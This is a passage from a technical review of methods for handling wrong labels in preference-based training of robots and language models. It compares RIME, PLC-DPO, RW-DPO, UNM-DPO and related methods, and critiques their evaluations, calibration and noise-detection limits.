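The researchers conclude that methods without explicit denoising outperform the noise-robust method, RIME, in most settings. This overstates the case against RIME, because it compares RIME with the best of three alternatives. If all four methods were equally good, each would fail to come first about 75% of the time. RIME's average final return was not the highest in 81% of settings on Cheetah, 50% on Walker and 28% on Quadruped, although the researchers report 94%, 63% and 56%. RIME did better than PEBBLE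 in 93 of the 132 settings with feature-dependent noise (70%), compared with 83% under uniform noise.

Many comparisons are uncertain because returns often varied by 100 points or more between runs on the walking and running tasks. For one hybrid noise, the researchers tried several weightings of the two scores and chose a different one for each task and noise level. If they chose the most damaging weightings, that noise will look harder than it would with a weighting fixed in advance.

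RIME's advantage under uniform noise also differs between studies. On Walker with 30% of labels flipped, RIME scored 310 points higher than PEBBLE in its original paper but 172 points lower in the 2026 study, although RIME had the same number of labels in both. On Quadruped, the 2026 result was much closer to the original, in which RIME scored 301 and PEBBLE 165 with 4,000 labels each.

### How wrong labels get past the filter

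On Button Press, PEBBLE did better with margin-dependent noise than with uniform noise at every noise level, while RIME did worse. With 30% wrong labels, changing from uniform to margin-dependent noise raised PEBBLE's return from 259 to 518 but lowered RIME's from 2,782 to 865. The margin-dependent flips therefore seem to do less damage by themselves, but RIME's filter helps much less against them.

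RIME's thresholds help explain this. When the model predicts a tie, the correct label and its reverse both have a loss of log 2, or 0.693. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, the threshold settled at 0.972 on Walker and 0.711 on Button Press, so RIME would accept a flipped near-tie on either task. On Walker, it would accept a flipped label even if the model gave the correct order a probability of 62%. The theoretical bound does not help, because it separates correct labels from flipped ones only when ρ is below 0.693.

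The reward model trains on any flipped label that passes the filter. If these labels follow a pattern, the model can learn it and apply it to similar clips. The wrong labels then have low losses and the correct ones have high losses, so RIME keeps the wrong labels and ignores or reverses the correct ones. The robot learns from this reward model, so the model's errors also affect which clips the teacher sees next. Uniform flips are less dangerous because they have no pattern that the model could apply to new pairs.

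Adversarial noise tests this weakness directly. With 30% of labels wrong, switching from uniform to adversarial noise lowered RIME's return from 2,782 to 714 on Button Press and from 313 to 85 on Quadruped. But on Walker, RIME did better under adversarial noise at every noise level, so low-loss flips do not always cause more damage than uniform noise.

The filter can also work when errors follow a learnable pattern. Trajectory-feature noise follows a simple rule, yet RIME beat PEBBLE in 23 of 24 settings. The researchers suggest that the regular pattern makes these errors easier to detect. That could happen if the reward model first learns the true preference from other clips, because flipped labels on high-torque clips would then have high losses. FA-DPO's warm-up also relies on the model learning true preferences before it learns the errors.

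On Walker with trajectory-similarity noise, the researchers also tried removing the pairs most likely to be wrong, assuming they knew which feature caused the errors. When they also knew the error rate, this consistently improved on RIME. When they did not, keeping only the half of the pairs least likely to be wrong still helped at 30% and 40% noise. A feature-based flip model would have to learn this information from the labels, which is much harder.

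### Vision-language models as teachers

The language-model test used three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that processes images and text. In CartPole, the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart. In Soccer, a robot arm must move a ball into a goal. The teacher compared two images and could decline to choose when it was unsure or saw no difference. The next table compares its labels with uniform flips at the same rate. Higher returns are better, even when negative.

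| Task and model size | Wrong labels | Return with the model's labels | Return with uniform flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 7B | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole, 32B | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole, 72B | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer, 7B | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer, 32B | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer, 72B | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

The smallest model mislabelled almost half the CartPole pairs, but the robot still learned a useful policy. Most errors involved images where the pole leaned at similar angles, so the labels distinguished clearly good positions from bad ones. When labels were flipped uniformly at random at the same rate, the robot failed the task.

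The 32-billion-parameter model's own errors, however, did more damage than uniform flips. The larger models had only one run each, so the results do not show a reliable relationship between model size and performance. No teacher enabled the robot to solve Soccer, although errors there also often involved similar images. In one pair, the model failed to detect that the ball was already in the goal.

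### What carries over to language models

The problem with near-ties also applies to DPO, so ROPO and similar methods may miss errors on pairs that the model has not yet learned to order. The Button Press results also show that one type of noise can be easier than another for ordinary training to handle but harder for a correction method. An experiment that measures only the correction's performance would not show this.

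The returns do not carry over. Each simulated task has a known reward, so the researchers can measure performance without using another model to score it. Oracle also orders even very close clips correctly, so the teacher's deliberate errors are the only label noise, unlike in natural preference data.

RIME's training also differs from DPO on a fixed dataset because its reward model shapes the robot's behaviour and therefore the clips that the teacher labels later. This feedback can compound an early mistake, but new clips can also help correct it.

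Finally, the comparisons involve short movements within one task. Two 50-step clips of Cheetah have the same format and length, so subtracting one from the other gives a meaningful distance. There is no measure of similarity as natural for a language model's long answers, and changing a single number can make a correct solution wrong. A language model also has to learn from many different prompts, often with one label each, whereas the robot experiments used between 1,000 and 80,000 labels for a single task.

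## Annotator noise and model uncertainty look alike in a confidence weight

Suppose a model's margin is close to zero on two pairs. One pair compares a playful birthday message with a sober one, and ten annotators split five to five. The other compares two answers about Finnish inheritance law, and all ten annotators prefer the same answer, but the model had almost no training data on the subject. A margin of zero is already right for the birthday pair, so an eleventh label would add little, whereas the model still has nearly everything to learn about the inheritance pair.

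The doubt about the birthday pair is annotator noise, which would remain even if the model were perfect, while the doubt about the inheritance pair is model uncertainty, which shrinks as the model learns the subject. Ordinary DPO handles both if it trains on all twenty labels. At a margin of zero, each label has a gradient weight of 0.5, so the birthday pair's ten labels cancel out and the inheritance pair's ten add up. But most datasets have only one label per pair, and any weight based on the margin alone is then the same for both pairs. With a flip rate of 20%, for example, the mixture likelihood gives each label a weight of 0.30.

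In PLC-DPO, Cho and colleagues count a pair as tied if the responses are similarly good or bad, or if the margin gives too little evidence of which one is preferred, so the tied state combines the two kinds of doubt. The tied loss then holds the margin near zero, which suits the birthday pair but stops the model from learning the inheritance pair.

### Overconfidence can make reversal a mistake

Let p be the probability that the intended label favours the recorded response, and ε the flip rate. The chance that the recorded label is a flip is

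ε(1 − p) / [ε(1 − p) + (1 − ε)p]

This exceeds one half only when p is below ε. If 20% of labels are flipped, reversing a label is therefore more likely to help than to harm only when p is below 0.2.

If the model's p = 0.1 is correct, the chance of a flip is 69%, as calculated earlier. If the correct value is 0.3, the chance is 0.14/0.38, or 37%, and reversing a hundred such labels would correct about 37 and spoil about 63. The model would make this mistake if its margins were 2.6 times too large, giving −2.2 instead of −0.85. A wrong flip rate can cause the same problem. With p = 0.1 and a flip rate of 5% instead of 20%, the chance of a flip is only 32%.

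Standardizing the margins, as PLC-DPO and RW-DPO do, discards evidence of how much the model has learned. Two models get the same standardized margins even if one's raw margins are all a hundred times smaller than the other's. If the standardized margins followed a normal distribution centred on zero, RW-DPO's cutoff of 0.85 would flag a fifth of all labels even if none were flipped. Cho and colleagues warn against reading PLC-DPO's shares as calibrated probabilities.

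Reward models trained on human votes can also be badly overconfident. The table gives Brier scores for the 3-billion-parameter models that Fang and colleagues trained. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A model that always predicts 50% gets 0.25.

| Training data and benchmark | Bradley–Terry, majority votes | Bradley–Terry, vote shares | Normal model, no anchors | With DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors |
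|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, RewardBench | 0.194 | 0.209 | 0.201 | 0.167 |
| MultiPref, PPE-P | 0.295 | 0.236 | 0.242 | 0.239 |
| HelpSteer3, RewardBench | 0.178 | 0.169 | 0.168 | 0.141 |
| HelpSteer3, PPE-P | 0.285 | 0.267 | 0.264 | 0.246 |

On PPE-P, both Bradley–Terry models trained on HelpSteer3 chose the right response about 60% of the time, yet scored worse than a constant prediction of 50% because their confidence was far too high for their accuracy. Flip probabilities calculated from such predictions would mark many correct labels for reversal.

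Training on vote shares instead of majority votes improved the Brier score in three of the four rows, and adding anchors to the normal model improved it in all four. But Brier scores also depend on accuracy, and the anchored models were more accurate than the unanchored ones in every row, so part of their improvement is unrelated to calibration.

### What one label can reveal to a perfect model

Even a perfectly calibrated model could not reliably identify flipped labels on close pairs. Under the detection limit of Luo and colleagues, when a label is equally likely to be flipped or intact, even a method that knows the true reward gap d has an error rate of at least 1/(1 + e^|d|). The best rule is to call a label flipped if it favours the worse response. This rule fails whenever the annotator preferred the worse response, because an intact label then looks flipped and a flipped one looks intact.

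The rule changes if flips are less common. If 20% of labels are flipped, a label favoring the worse response is probably a flip only when the gap exceeds log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. On closer pairs, the best policy is to call no label flipped, which is wrong for the 20% that are.

| Reward gap | Lowest error rate, 50% flips | Lowest error rate, 20% flips | Chance that a label for the worse response is a flip, 20% flips |
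|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 12% | 12% | 65% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 93% |

At a tie, the label gives no information about whether it is a flip. A larger model or more pairs cannot remove this limit, because the calculation already assumes perfect knowledge of the gap. Finding every flip is even harder. With 100 pairs at a gap of 2 and a 50% chance that each label is flipped, the best method would classify all 100 correctly about three times in a million.

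Flips on close pairs also bias estimates of preference strength. Luo and colleagues point out that these flips look like ordinary Bradley–Terry disagreement, so they make annotators seem less decided than they are. Clear pairs can still show the direction of preference, but they provide almost no information about its size, because their labels would be nearly unanimous at any large gap. One label cannot show whether a particular pair's reliability is 0.6 or 0.9; that requires repeated labels or a further assumption.

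### Corrections that confirm themselves

Each correction changes the model that decides the next one. Suppose a model wrongly disagrees with a correct label, with a margin of −2, and so gives it a probability of 12%. If the method reverses the label, training pushes the margin lower. At −3, the original label's probability is 5%, and the reversal seems better justified than before, although there is no new evidence.

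Down-weighting carries a milder version of this risk. The label then does less to correct the model's mistake, so errors learned from similar pairs can move the margin further in the wrong direction.

Luo and colleagues observed a related problem in RW-DPO, where down-weighting contradicted labels makes the margins larger after each round of fitting. A fixed cut on the raw margins would therefore flag more and more labels. Dividing the margins by their spread addresses that growth but does not check whether the flags are correct. The consistency theorem for RW-DPO does not rule out self-confirmation either. It assumes a good starting direction, and its bound on the direction error grows at least 3.4-fold with each round, so the theorem covers a fixed number of rounds and does not show that further rounds help.

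In the language-model test, the proportion of flagged labels that were flips rose from 17–42% after one pass through the data to 24–50% after two, across different flip rates. More training seems to have made the flags more accurate, but the one-pass results also appear to use a lower cut, which flags milder contradictions and could account for some of the difference.

Cho and colleagues rely on PLC-DPO's warm-up, its limit on uncertain corrections and its frozen reference model to restrain self-confirmation. PLC-DPO also treats its shares as constants during each update, but this prevents feedback only within that update, because the next one computes new shares from the changed model. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margin can be misleading when the trained model and the reference share systematic errors.

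Their diagnostics use UltraFeedback, mostly with 20% of the training labels flipped at random. They measure detection with AUROC, the chance that a random flipped pair has a higher flipped share than a random unflipped one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

- **Longer warm-up:** Extending ordinary DPO from 7% to 30% of training left AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.734 instead of 0.731. The average win rate on three benchmarks rose from 71.0% to 73.6%.
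- **Timing:** The first fifth of training contributed only 1.9% of the total correction weight.
- **Outside agreement:** On 8,000 unmodified held-out pairs, the Skywork reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels. PLC-DPO's flipped share predicted these disagreements with an AUROC of 0.779.

The warm-up result suggests that early corrections did not make many mistakes permanent. But random flips are an easy case, because they contain no pattern for the model to learn and then confirm. In the earlier test with corrupted hard pairs, AUROC was 0.29 at a 5% flip rate and rose above 0.5 only at 30%. Self-confirmation could produce this result, but so could a model that misjudged those pairs before any correction began.

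The agreement with Skywork is more informative in one respect, because PLC-DPO did not train on the held-out labels. But Skywork is also the judge for most of the paper's win rates, so corrections that move a model towards Skywork's preferences will tend to raise those win rates even where Skywork is wrong and the label is right. Running the same test on a plain DPO model would show how much of the agreement comes from the corrections.

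An ablation without injected noise shows that uncontrolled corrections can hurt performance. Removing both the warm-up and the limit on uncertain corrections lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average win rate over DPO from 59.0% to 48.9%. In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model, removing the warm-up alone lowered the win rate only slightly, from 58.3% to 57.9%. The limit on uncertain corrections may therefore matter more than the warm-up, although the two tests used different models and benchmarks.

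### Comparing the weights with human disagreement

In the MultiPref test described earlier, PLC-DPO's tied share was 0.081 on the 4,413 unanimous pairs and 0.100 on the 1,274 pairs where annotators most often chose a tie. This difference is small, since the three shares add up to 1. If the tied share measured annotator noise, it should be much higher on pairs that divide people.

The tied share depends only on the standardized margin, so the test shows that margins are slightly closer to their average on pairs that divide people, but not why. The unanimous pairs with the highest tied shares would be more informative. A real tie is unlikely when people agree, so those pairs would show how often the model's uncertainty looks like a tie.

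*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* tests whether recorded preference strength predicts agreement between annotators. It uses HelpSteer3, where annotators rate each comparison from −3 to 3. For each pair, the researchers withheld one annotator's rating and kept the case if all the others favoured the same response. They compared the average strength of the remaining ratings with the direction of the withheld one.

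| Average strength of the other ratings | Withheld votes | Votes in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

The strongest group agreed 3.65 points more often than the weakest (95% confidence interval 2.98 to 4.32). In a larger sample from the same dataset, the difference was 4.2 points. The researchers caution that the result applies only when the remaining annotators already agree. They add that it cannot distinguish a larger reward gap from less noise, and does not show that the strength levels are equally spaced.

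A more serious problem is that HelpSteer3's filter removed every pair whose three closest ratings differed by more than two points. The ratings in the audit exclude zero, so if two annotators answered 2, a third who favoured the other response would have answered −1 or lower. That is at least three points away, and the filter would have removed the pair. Annotators in the remaining pairs can disagree about which response is better only when one rating of −1 is set against two ratings of 1, or the reverse. The two perfect scores therefore follow from the filter, and the audit provides little evidence about how strength relates to agreement before filtering.

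### Separating the two kinds of doubt

Repeated labels measure disagreement without relying on a model. Ten votes would distinguish the birthday pair from the inheritance pair almost perfectly, because an evenly divided population gives ten identical votes only 0.2% of the time. Three votes are much weaker evidence, because the same population gives three identical votes a quarter of the time. A developer could save money by collecting extra votes only on pairs with small or strongly negative margins, where the two kinds of doubt call for different treatment. But a split vote alone doesn't show whether annotators have different preferences or their labels are often flipped.

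Ensembles estimate model uncertainty instead. A developer trains several reward models on the same data, for example with different random starting points, and compares their predictions. Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, used a group of reward models to estimate preference strength, an early example of the approach. An average near zero is ambiguous by itself, but the spread between models helps explain it. If p is one model's predicted probability and p̄ is the average over the ensemble, then

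p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p between models

If each model in an ensemble predicts the probability p that the first item in a pair is preferred, the average of p(1 − p) estimates annotator noise, and the variance of p between models estimates model uncertainty. If ten models all predict 50% for a pair, these terms are 0.25 and 0. If five predict 95% and five predict 5%, the average prediction is still 50%, but the terms are about 0.05 and 0.20. A weight based on the average prediction would treat both pairs alike, even though the models' disagreement on the second pair shows that it needs more training data.

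The spread between reward models is a reliable estimate of uncertainty only if the models differ enough to make different mistakes. Models that start from the same language model and learn from the same biased labels can make the same mistake. Their small spread would then make a systematic error look like well-founded confidence.

Held-out scoring addresses self-confirmation more directly. Each of UNM-DPO's five pilot models scores only prompts that it did not train on, so a pair's own label cannot affect the margin used to assess it. But this does not separate annotator noise from model uncertainty. The researchers say that a pilot's shortfall on a prompt may reflect annotator uncertainty, a difficult task or some other pilot error. The five pilots also do not form an ensemble for this purpose, because only one of them is held out from any given prompt. Estimating both uncertainties would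 require several pilots for each held-out group. Even then, a dataset-wide bias towards long answers would affect every pilot.

The anchored reward model from Fang and colleagues predicts annotator disagreement as a standard deviation for each response. Without anchors, the predicted mean and standard deviation were strongly correlated, so the model was not separating quality from disagreement well. Anchors weakened that correlation. The model kept most of its accuracy gain on RewardBench when the researchers used only half the anchor labels.

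Fang and colleagues group ensembles and mean-and-variance models together as ways to predict a distribution of rewards, but the spread means something different in each. The standard deviation in the anchored model represents variation between judgments, and it should stay large on a divisive response however much data is added. Uncertainty about the model's predictions should shrink with more data, and their theorem describes how fast the estimation errors shrink. But the model does not output this uncertainty for individual responses, so on an unfamiliar subject it could predict a wrong mean and a small standard deviation.

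A direct test would be to retrain without one subject in the training data and compare the predictions before and after. On pairs about that subject, the ensemble members' predictions should differ more from each other, while the predicted level of human disagreement should stay about the same. If the predicted disagreement also rose, it would reflect the model's uncertainty as well as the annotators' differences.

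## Results on preference data with no added noise

Tests on data with no added noise most closely match how a developer would use these methods. Their results are harder to interpret, because nobody can check which labels a method should have corrected, and because a uniform correction needs a flip rate, which is unknown for this data.

Some results described earlier favour instance-dependent methods on unmodified data. γ-PO beat label smoothing by about two points on all four base models, and wDPO beat rDPO by 13 points on safety preferences. The table covers five more studies, four of which introduced FA-DPO, PLC-DPO, RW-DPO and UNM-DPO. The fifth is *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, in which Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) learned a weight for each training pair from a smaller set of trusted comparisons.

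| Study | Training data and source of labels | Uniform corrections compared | Judge or measure | Tuning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues (FA-DPO) | UltraFeedback (GPT-4) and HH_Golden (preferred responses replaced with better ones) | cDPO, rDPO | DeepSeek-V3; accuracy | No ε listed for cDPO or rDPO | Higher accuracy, similar win rate |
| Cho and colleagues (PLC-DPO) | UltraFeedback, HH_Golden and two others; separately, HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | RE-PO; cDPO on UltraFeedback only; an "rDPO" of uncertain form | Skywork, with a smaller check by Claude | One preset for PLC-DPO, published settings for the others | 60.5% over DPO; next best 55.5% |
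| Luo and colleagues (RW-DPO) | 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs (GPT-4) | None without flips | Skywork; accuracy | Cut chosen on data with 20% flips | RW-DPO 52.8% and PLC-DPO 53.8% over DPO |
| *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (UNM-DPO) | HelpSteer3 (human annotators) | None | Skywork; GPT-4.1 on AlpacaEval | Other methods not fully retuned | Best version 65.3% over DPO; other methods mixed |
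| Driss and colleagues (learned weights) | 155,577 votes by users of Arena | None | Loss on held-out labels | Early stopping on 100 separate examples | Loss of 0.578; best data-selection method 0.619 |

### FA-DPO improved accuracy but not win rate

Xu and colleagues trained only their smallest model, Pythia-1B, on data without added flips. They gave the flip model all six features, not just the length features, so that it could fit whatever errors the original data contained. All figures in the table are percentages, and win rates are against the model before preference training.

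| Method | UltraFeedback accuracy | UltraFeedback win rate | HH_Golden accuracy | HH_Golden win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2 | 67.0 | 98.9 | 87.0 |
| cDPO | 67.2 | 66.7 | 99.2 | 88.4 |
| rDPO | 70.1 | 65.6 | 96.8 | 77.3 |
| ROPO | 70.8 | 66.8 | 98.8 | 70.5 |
| FA-DPO | 73.1 | 66.9 | 99.6 | 88.7 |

On UltraFeedback, FA-DPO was 2.9 points more accurate at predicting GPT-4's preferences than rDPO, the better of the two uniform corrections. The test set has about 1,400 pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the lead is probably real. But FA-DPO didn't write noticeably better answers. All five win rates lie within 1.4 points of one another, which is about the standard error of a single win rate.

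The accuracy test may also favour FA-DPO. The models trained on all 61,100 pairs, including the 31% or so with score differences of 0.5 or less, but the researchers removed such close pairs from the test set. A method that gives close pairs less influence can therefore do well on this test even if their labels are no worse than those of other pairs. FA-DPO can reduce the influence of close pairs because one of its features is the difference between the two responses' rewards.

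HH_Golden leaves little room for improvement. cDPO's uniform correction did practically as well there as FA-DPO, which led by 0.4 points in accuracy and 0.3 in win rate.

### PLC-DPO's 57 comparisons

Cho and colleagues used four training sets, with up to three base models and seven benchmarks. The training sets were UltraFeedback, HH_Golden, 60,000 pairs from Nectar (a dataset for training on AI feedback), and ORPO-mix-40k (a community mixture of preference data). They compared each method head-to-head with DPO trained on the same data, so DPO scores 50% by definition. The number of comparisons is in brackets.

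| Method | All (57) | HH_Golden (15) | UltraFeedback (21) | ORPO-mix (7) | Nectar (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 60.5% | 74.3% | 60.7% | 50.2% | 50.6% |
| rDPO | 55.5% | 78.9% | 45.4% | 48.1% | 49.2% |
| Dr. DPO | 50.3% | 52.7% | 50.2% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| γ-PO | 49.7% | 51.2% | 49.6% | 48.9% | 48.7% |
| RE-PO | 49.2% | 50.4% | 48.0% | 48.8% | 49.9% |
| ROPO | 46.7% | 39.0% | 59.6% | 48.9% | 34.6% |

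PLC-DPO had the best average but came first outright in only 22 of 57 comparisons. On UltraFeedback, ROPO beat it in 8 of 21, including four of the seven with Llama 3 8B. On HH_Golden, rDPO beat it in 11 of 15. PLC-DPO also lost to plain DPO eight times, always with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on Nectar or ORPO-mix. Its worst result was 41.2%, on MT-bench.

Much of the overall average comes from HH_Golden. Without that dataset, PLC-DPO's mean drops to 55.6% and every other method's falls below 50%. ROPO was the least consistent method. It nearly matched PLC-DPO on UltraFeedback but had a win rate of only 12.7% in one comparison after training on Nectar.

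These results are weaker evidence about uniform corrections than the table suggests. As noted earlier, the rDPO baseline may be a method for controlling response length, and the low β used in training may have hurt the performance of RE-PO, the closest substitute for a constant-rate mixture. The 57 comparisons omit cDPO, which appears only in the main UltraFeedback tests. The next table averages the seven benchmarks in those tests and overlaps with the previous table only for the largest model.

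| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Phi-2 2.7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 46.3% | 46.4% | 45.5% |
| rDPO | 50.6% | 47.2% | 48.3% |
| Dr. DPO | 50.8% | 51.1% | 47.4% |
| RE-PO | 53.4% | 51.3% | 44.0% |
| ROPO | 51.3% | 60.0% | 59.3% |
| PLC-DPO | 54.2% | 59.4% | 63.3% |

PLC-DPO beat cDPO by 8 to 18 points, although the published settings do not give cDPO's ε. ROPO slightly outperformed PLC-DPO on Phi-2. With the smallest model, PLC-DPO lost to DPO on MT-bench (42.5%) and on HH-RLHF prompts (45.8%).

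Cho and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HH-RLHF itself, whose human labels probably contain many errors. Against DPO, PLC-DPO averaged 56.5%, ROPO 53.1%, rDPO 52.0% and RE-PO 46.7%. However, the summary of these results seems to average different benchmarks for different methods. For Nectar, PLC-DPO's reported 50.0% is the mean of three benchmarks, while rDPO's 46.7% is the mean of seven. PLC-DPO's mean over those seven was 48.4%. If the HH-RLHF averages mix benchmarks in the same way, PLC-DPO's lead there could be larger or smaller than it appears.

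### Why noise removal cannot explain the whole gain

In the tests by Luo and colleagues, DPO trained on the original labels scores 50%, and a method that undid every injected flip would only match it. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO scored higher, at 53.8% and 52.8% without added flips and 54.0% and 55.1% at a flip rate of 30%. Most or all of their lead at the 30% flip rate was therefore present without added noise.

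The methods might instead have corrected natural errors in UltraFeedback. If so, gains should be largest on the datasets with the most errors, but PLC-DPO showed the opposite pattern. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, its average win rate against DPO was 71.4% on HH_Golden, 63.3% on UltraFeedback and 56.5% on HH-RLHF. HH_Golden has very few wrong labels, since even a 1-billion-parameter model trained with DPO ordered 98.9% of the dataset's test pairs correctly. The datasets also differ in other ways, such as response quality, so this comparison is only suggestive.

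On the original labels, DPO reached 66.7% accuracy on held-out pairs, RW-DPO 65.1% and PLC-DPO 64.0%. As in the tests with injected flips, these results give no evidence that RW-DPO or PLC-DPO corrected errors. However, GPT-4 also labelled the held-out pairs, so correcting its consistent biases, unlike correcting random mistakes, could lower accuracy even if it improved the generated text. Human labels on the same pairs would show whether the lower accuracy reflects corrected biases.

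Another possible explanation is regularization, which means anything that stops a model from fitting its training labels too closely. The HH-RLHF experiment offers some support. The responses in that dataset come from older models and are often worse than what the Qwen model could already write. Training on them for long enough damaged the model under every method, but the damage came later with PLC-DPO. About 45% of the way through training, PLC-DPO's win rate on HH-RLHF prompts was 87.8%, compared with 62.0% to 73.8% for the other methods. A developer might gain more by stopping training early than by changing the loss.

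cDPO is also a regularizer, since it limits how large a margin can grow, but it did worse than DPO with all three models in the second table, so softening the labels alone does not produce the gain.

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO may make training stronger. At the start of training, all the margins are close to zero, so every label has nearly equal influence on the model. Labels that contradict the emerging pattern limit how far the model moves towards it. If a method gives them less weight, the model moves further in the direction that most labels favour, whether or not the down-weighted labels were wrong. The results after one and two passes through the original labels fit this explanation. Every win rate in the next table is against DPO trained for two passes on those labels.

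| Method | One pass | Two passes |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.8% | 50.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 48.5% | 53.8% |
| RW-DPO | 48.8% | 52.8% |

The second pass improved DPO by 12 points and the other two methods by only 4 or 5, so their lead over DPO narrowed from 11 points to 3 or 4. DPO may still have been undertrained, in which case a third pass or a higher learning rate might close the rest of the gap. The one-pass and two-pass results are not perfectly comparable, because RW-DPO used a lower cut in the one-pass runs.

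With 30% of the labels flipped, both methods beat DPO trained on the original labels only when they were trained for more than one pass. After one pass, both scored below 33%, compared with 37.8% for DPO on the original labels.

Cho and colleagues tried to rule out simpler explanations for PLC-DPO's results by testing two reduced versions. Against DPO, a version that only rescaled the margins averaged 51.2%, and one that down-weighted uncertain pairs without correcting any labels averaged 53.4%, compared with 59.0% for the full method. This suggests that neither rescaling nor simple down-weighting fully explains PLC-DPO's results. However, RW-DPO matched PLC-DPO in the language-model tests by down-weighting alone. They did not test whether plain DPO would catch up with more training in either comparison with the reduced versions.

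### Judges, seeds and settings

Skywork judged nearly all of PLC-DPO's comparisons. To check whether the results depended on the choice of judge, Cho and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare some of the same responses, in random order, for 200 of the 805 AlpacaEval 2 prompts and all 80 Vicuna prompts. The table gives win rates over DPO for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, Skywork | AlpacaEval 2, Claude | Vicuna, Skywork | Vicuna, Claude |
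|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 48.8% | 51.0% | 55.0% | 48.8% |
| γ-PO | 51.4% | 51.3% | 51.3% | 52.5% |
| ROPO | 58.9% | 56.5% | 71.9% | 55.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 61.4% | 56.8% | 76.9% | 61.3% |

PLC-DPO also ranked first when Claude was the judge, so its gain is not due only to Skywork's preferences. But the gain was much smaller with Claude. PLC-DPO's lead over DPO on Vicuna fell from 27 points to 11, and PLC-DPO and ROPO were half a win apart on AlpacaEval 2. The researchers present the Claude evaluation as an outside check on the main results, not a replacement for them.

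Differences between training runs are also large. Cho and colleagues trained DPO, ROPO and PLC-DPO with three random seeds each and compared every model with one fixed DPO model. DPO averaged 41.3% on Vicuna, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points, even though both sides were trained with DPO. PLC-DPO averaged 66.3% on Vicuna and 59.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 58.5% and 58.1% for ROPO. On UltraFeedback prompts, ROPO led 55.8% to 54.8%. Both methods clearly beat DPO, but the evidence that PLC-DPO beats ROPO is weaker.

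The researchers varied PLC-DPO's settings one at a time and found that all 24 variants beat DPO, with averages from 52.9% to 64.4%. They infer that the gain does not depend on one particular choice of settings. However, the range is much wider than PLC-DPO's lead over ROPO, and the researchers did not run a comparable search for the other methods. The default settings averaged 58.3% in this experiment, but the main results for the same model and three benchmarks average 65.7%. The researchers also compared three presets on the evaluation sets, so their choice of default may have favoured PLC-DPO.

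The unknown rate of natural flips also makes it harder to test baselines that assume a uniform flip rate. Luo and colleagues set the flip rate ε in cDPO and rDPO to the true rate of injected flips. With no injected flips, ε is zero and both losses reduce to DPO, so neither has a separate result on the original labels. But zero is correct only if UltraFeedback has no natural flips. A fair test would choose ε on held-out data, as Chowdhury and colleagues did on HH-RLHF.

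### Margin methods on human-labelled data

Results on UltraFeedback show how well a method handles GPT-4's errors, which may differ from people's. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* compares several margin methods on HelpSteer3, which has human labels, after retraining each for 150 updates from the same Llama models. The table gives win rates over DPO on 800 prompts, with 95% confidence intervals and Skywork as judge.

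| Method | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed target margin for each rated strength | 50.6% (47.2–53.9) | 54.8% (51.4–58.2) |
| ODPO | 51.4% (47.9–54.8) | 52.8% (49.4–56.2) |
| MMPO | 49.1% (45.8–52.4) | 45.8% (42.4–49.2) |
| γ-PO | 54.6% (51.3–57.9) | 49.8% (46.4–53.2) |
| β-DPO | 24.5% (21.6–27.6) | 8.7% (6.8–10.7) |
| SimPO | 51.2% (47.7–54.8) | 58.9% (55.6–62.4) |
| UNM-DPO, margin inside the division | 55.9% (52.4–59.3) | 55.8% (52.4–59.2) |
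| UNM-DPO with length normalization | 61.5% (58.1–64.8) | 65.3% (62.0–68.6) |

None of the first four methods clearly beat DPO with both models. MMPO did worse than DPO with the larger model, although it had beaten both DPO and cDPO on UltraFeedback in its original paper. The double smoothing described earlier may partly explain the difference, since it affects human labels but not UltraFeedback's labels.

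β-DPO failed badly. Its 8-billion-parameter model wrote responses more than twice as long as DPO's and won less than a tenth of comparisons. Rho's warning that β can become negative offers one possible cause, but so do unsuitable settings. The researchers took the settings for existing methods from earlier work and did not tune them exhaustively. They also trained each model only once, and the confidence intervals do not cover variation between training runs.

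The results also depended on the choice of prompts. The same 1-billion-parameter γ-PO model won 47.3% of comparisons on another sample of 400 prompts, seven points lower than in the table. Whether SimPO beat DPO depended on the evaluation. The 8-billion-parameter SimPO model did better than DPO when Skywork was the judge, but on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as judge and an adjustment for length, SimPO scored 15.3% against GPT-4 Turbo and DPO scored 16.4%.

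UNM-DPO with length normalization did best throughout, and the control described earlier suggests that its learned scale contributes to the gain. But the experiment did not include cDPO, rDPO or a constant-rate mixture, so it cannot show whether UNM-DPO beats a uniform noise correction. The experiment is also a mild test of natural noise because HelpSteer3 is filtered.

Data with several independent judgments per pair would allow a better test. Fang and colleagues trained on such data, and without anchors, their variable-noise model did not consistently beat a Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares. They did not test the usual case of one label per pair, however. Cho and colleagues used MultiPref only to examine a model they had already trained. One could instead train on one randomly chosen judgment per MultiPref pair and hold out the rest. The held-out judgments would show how often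 other annotators disagree with the labels that a method treats as unreliable. A constant-rate mixture trained on the same labels would provide the missing comparison.

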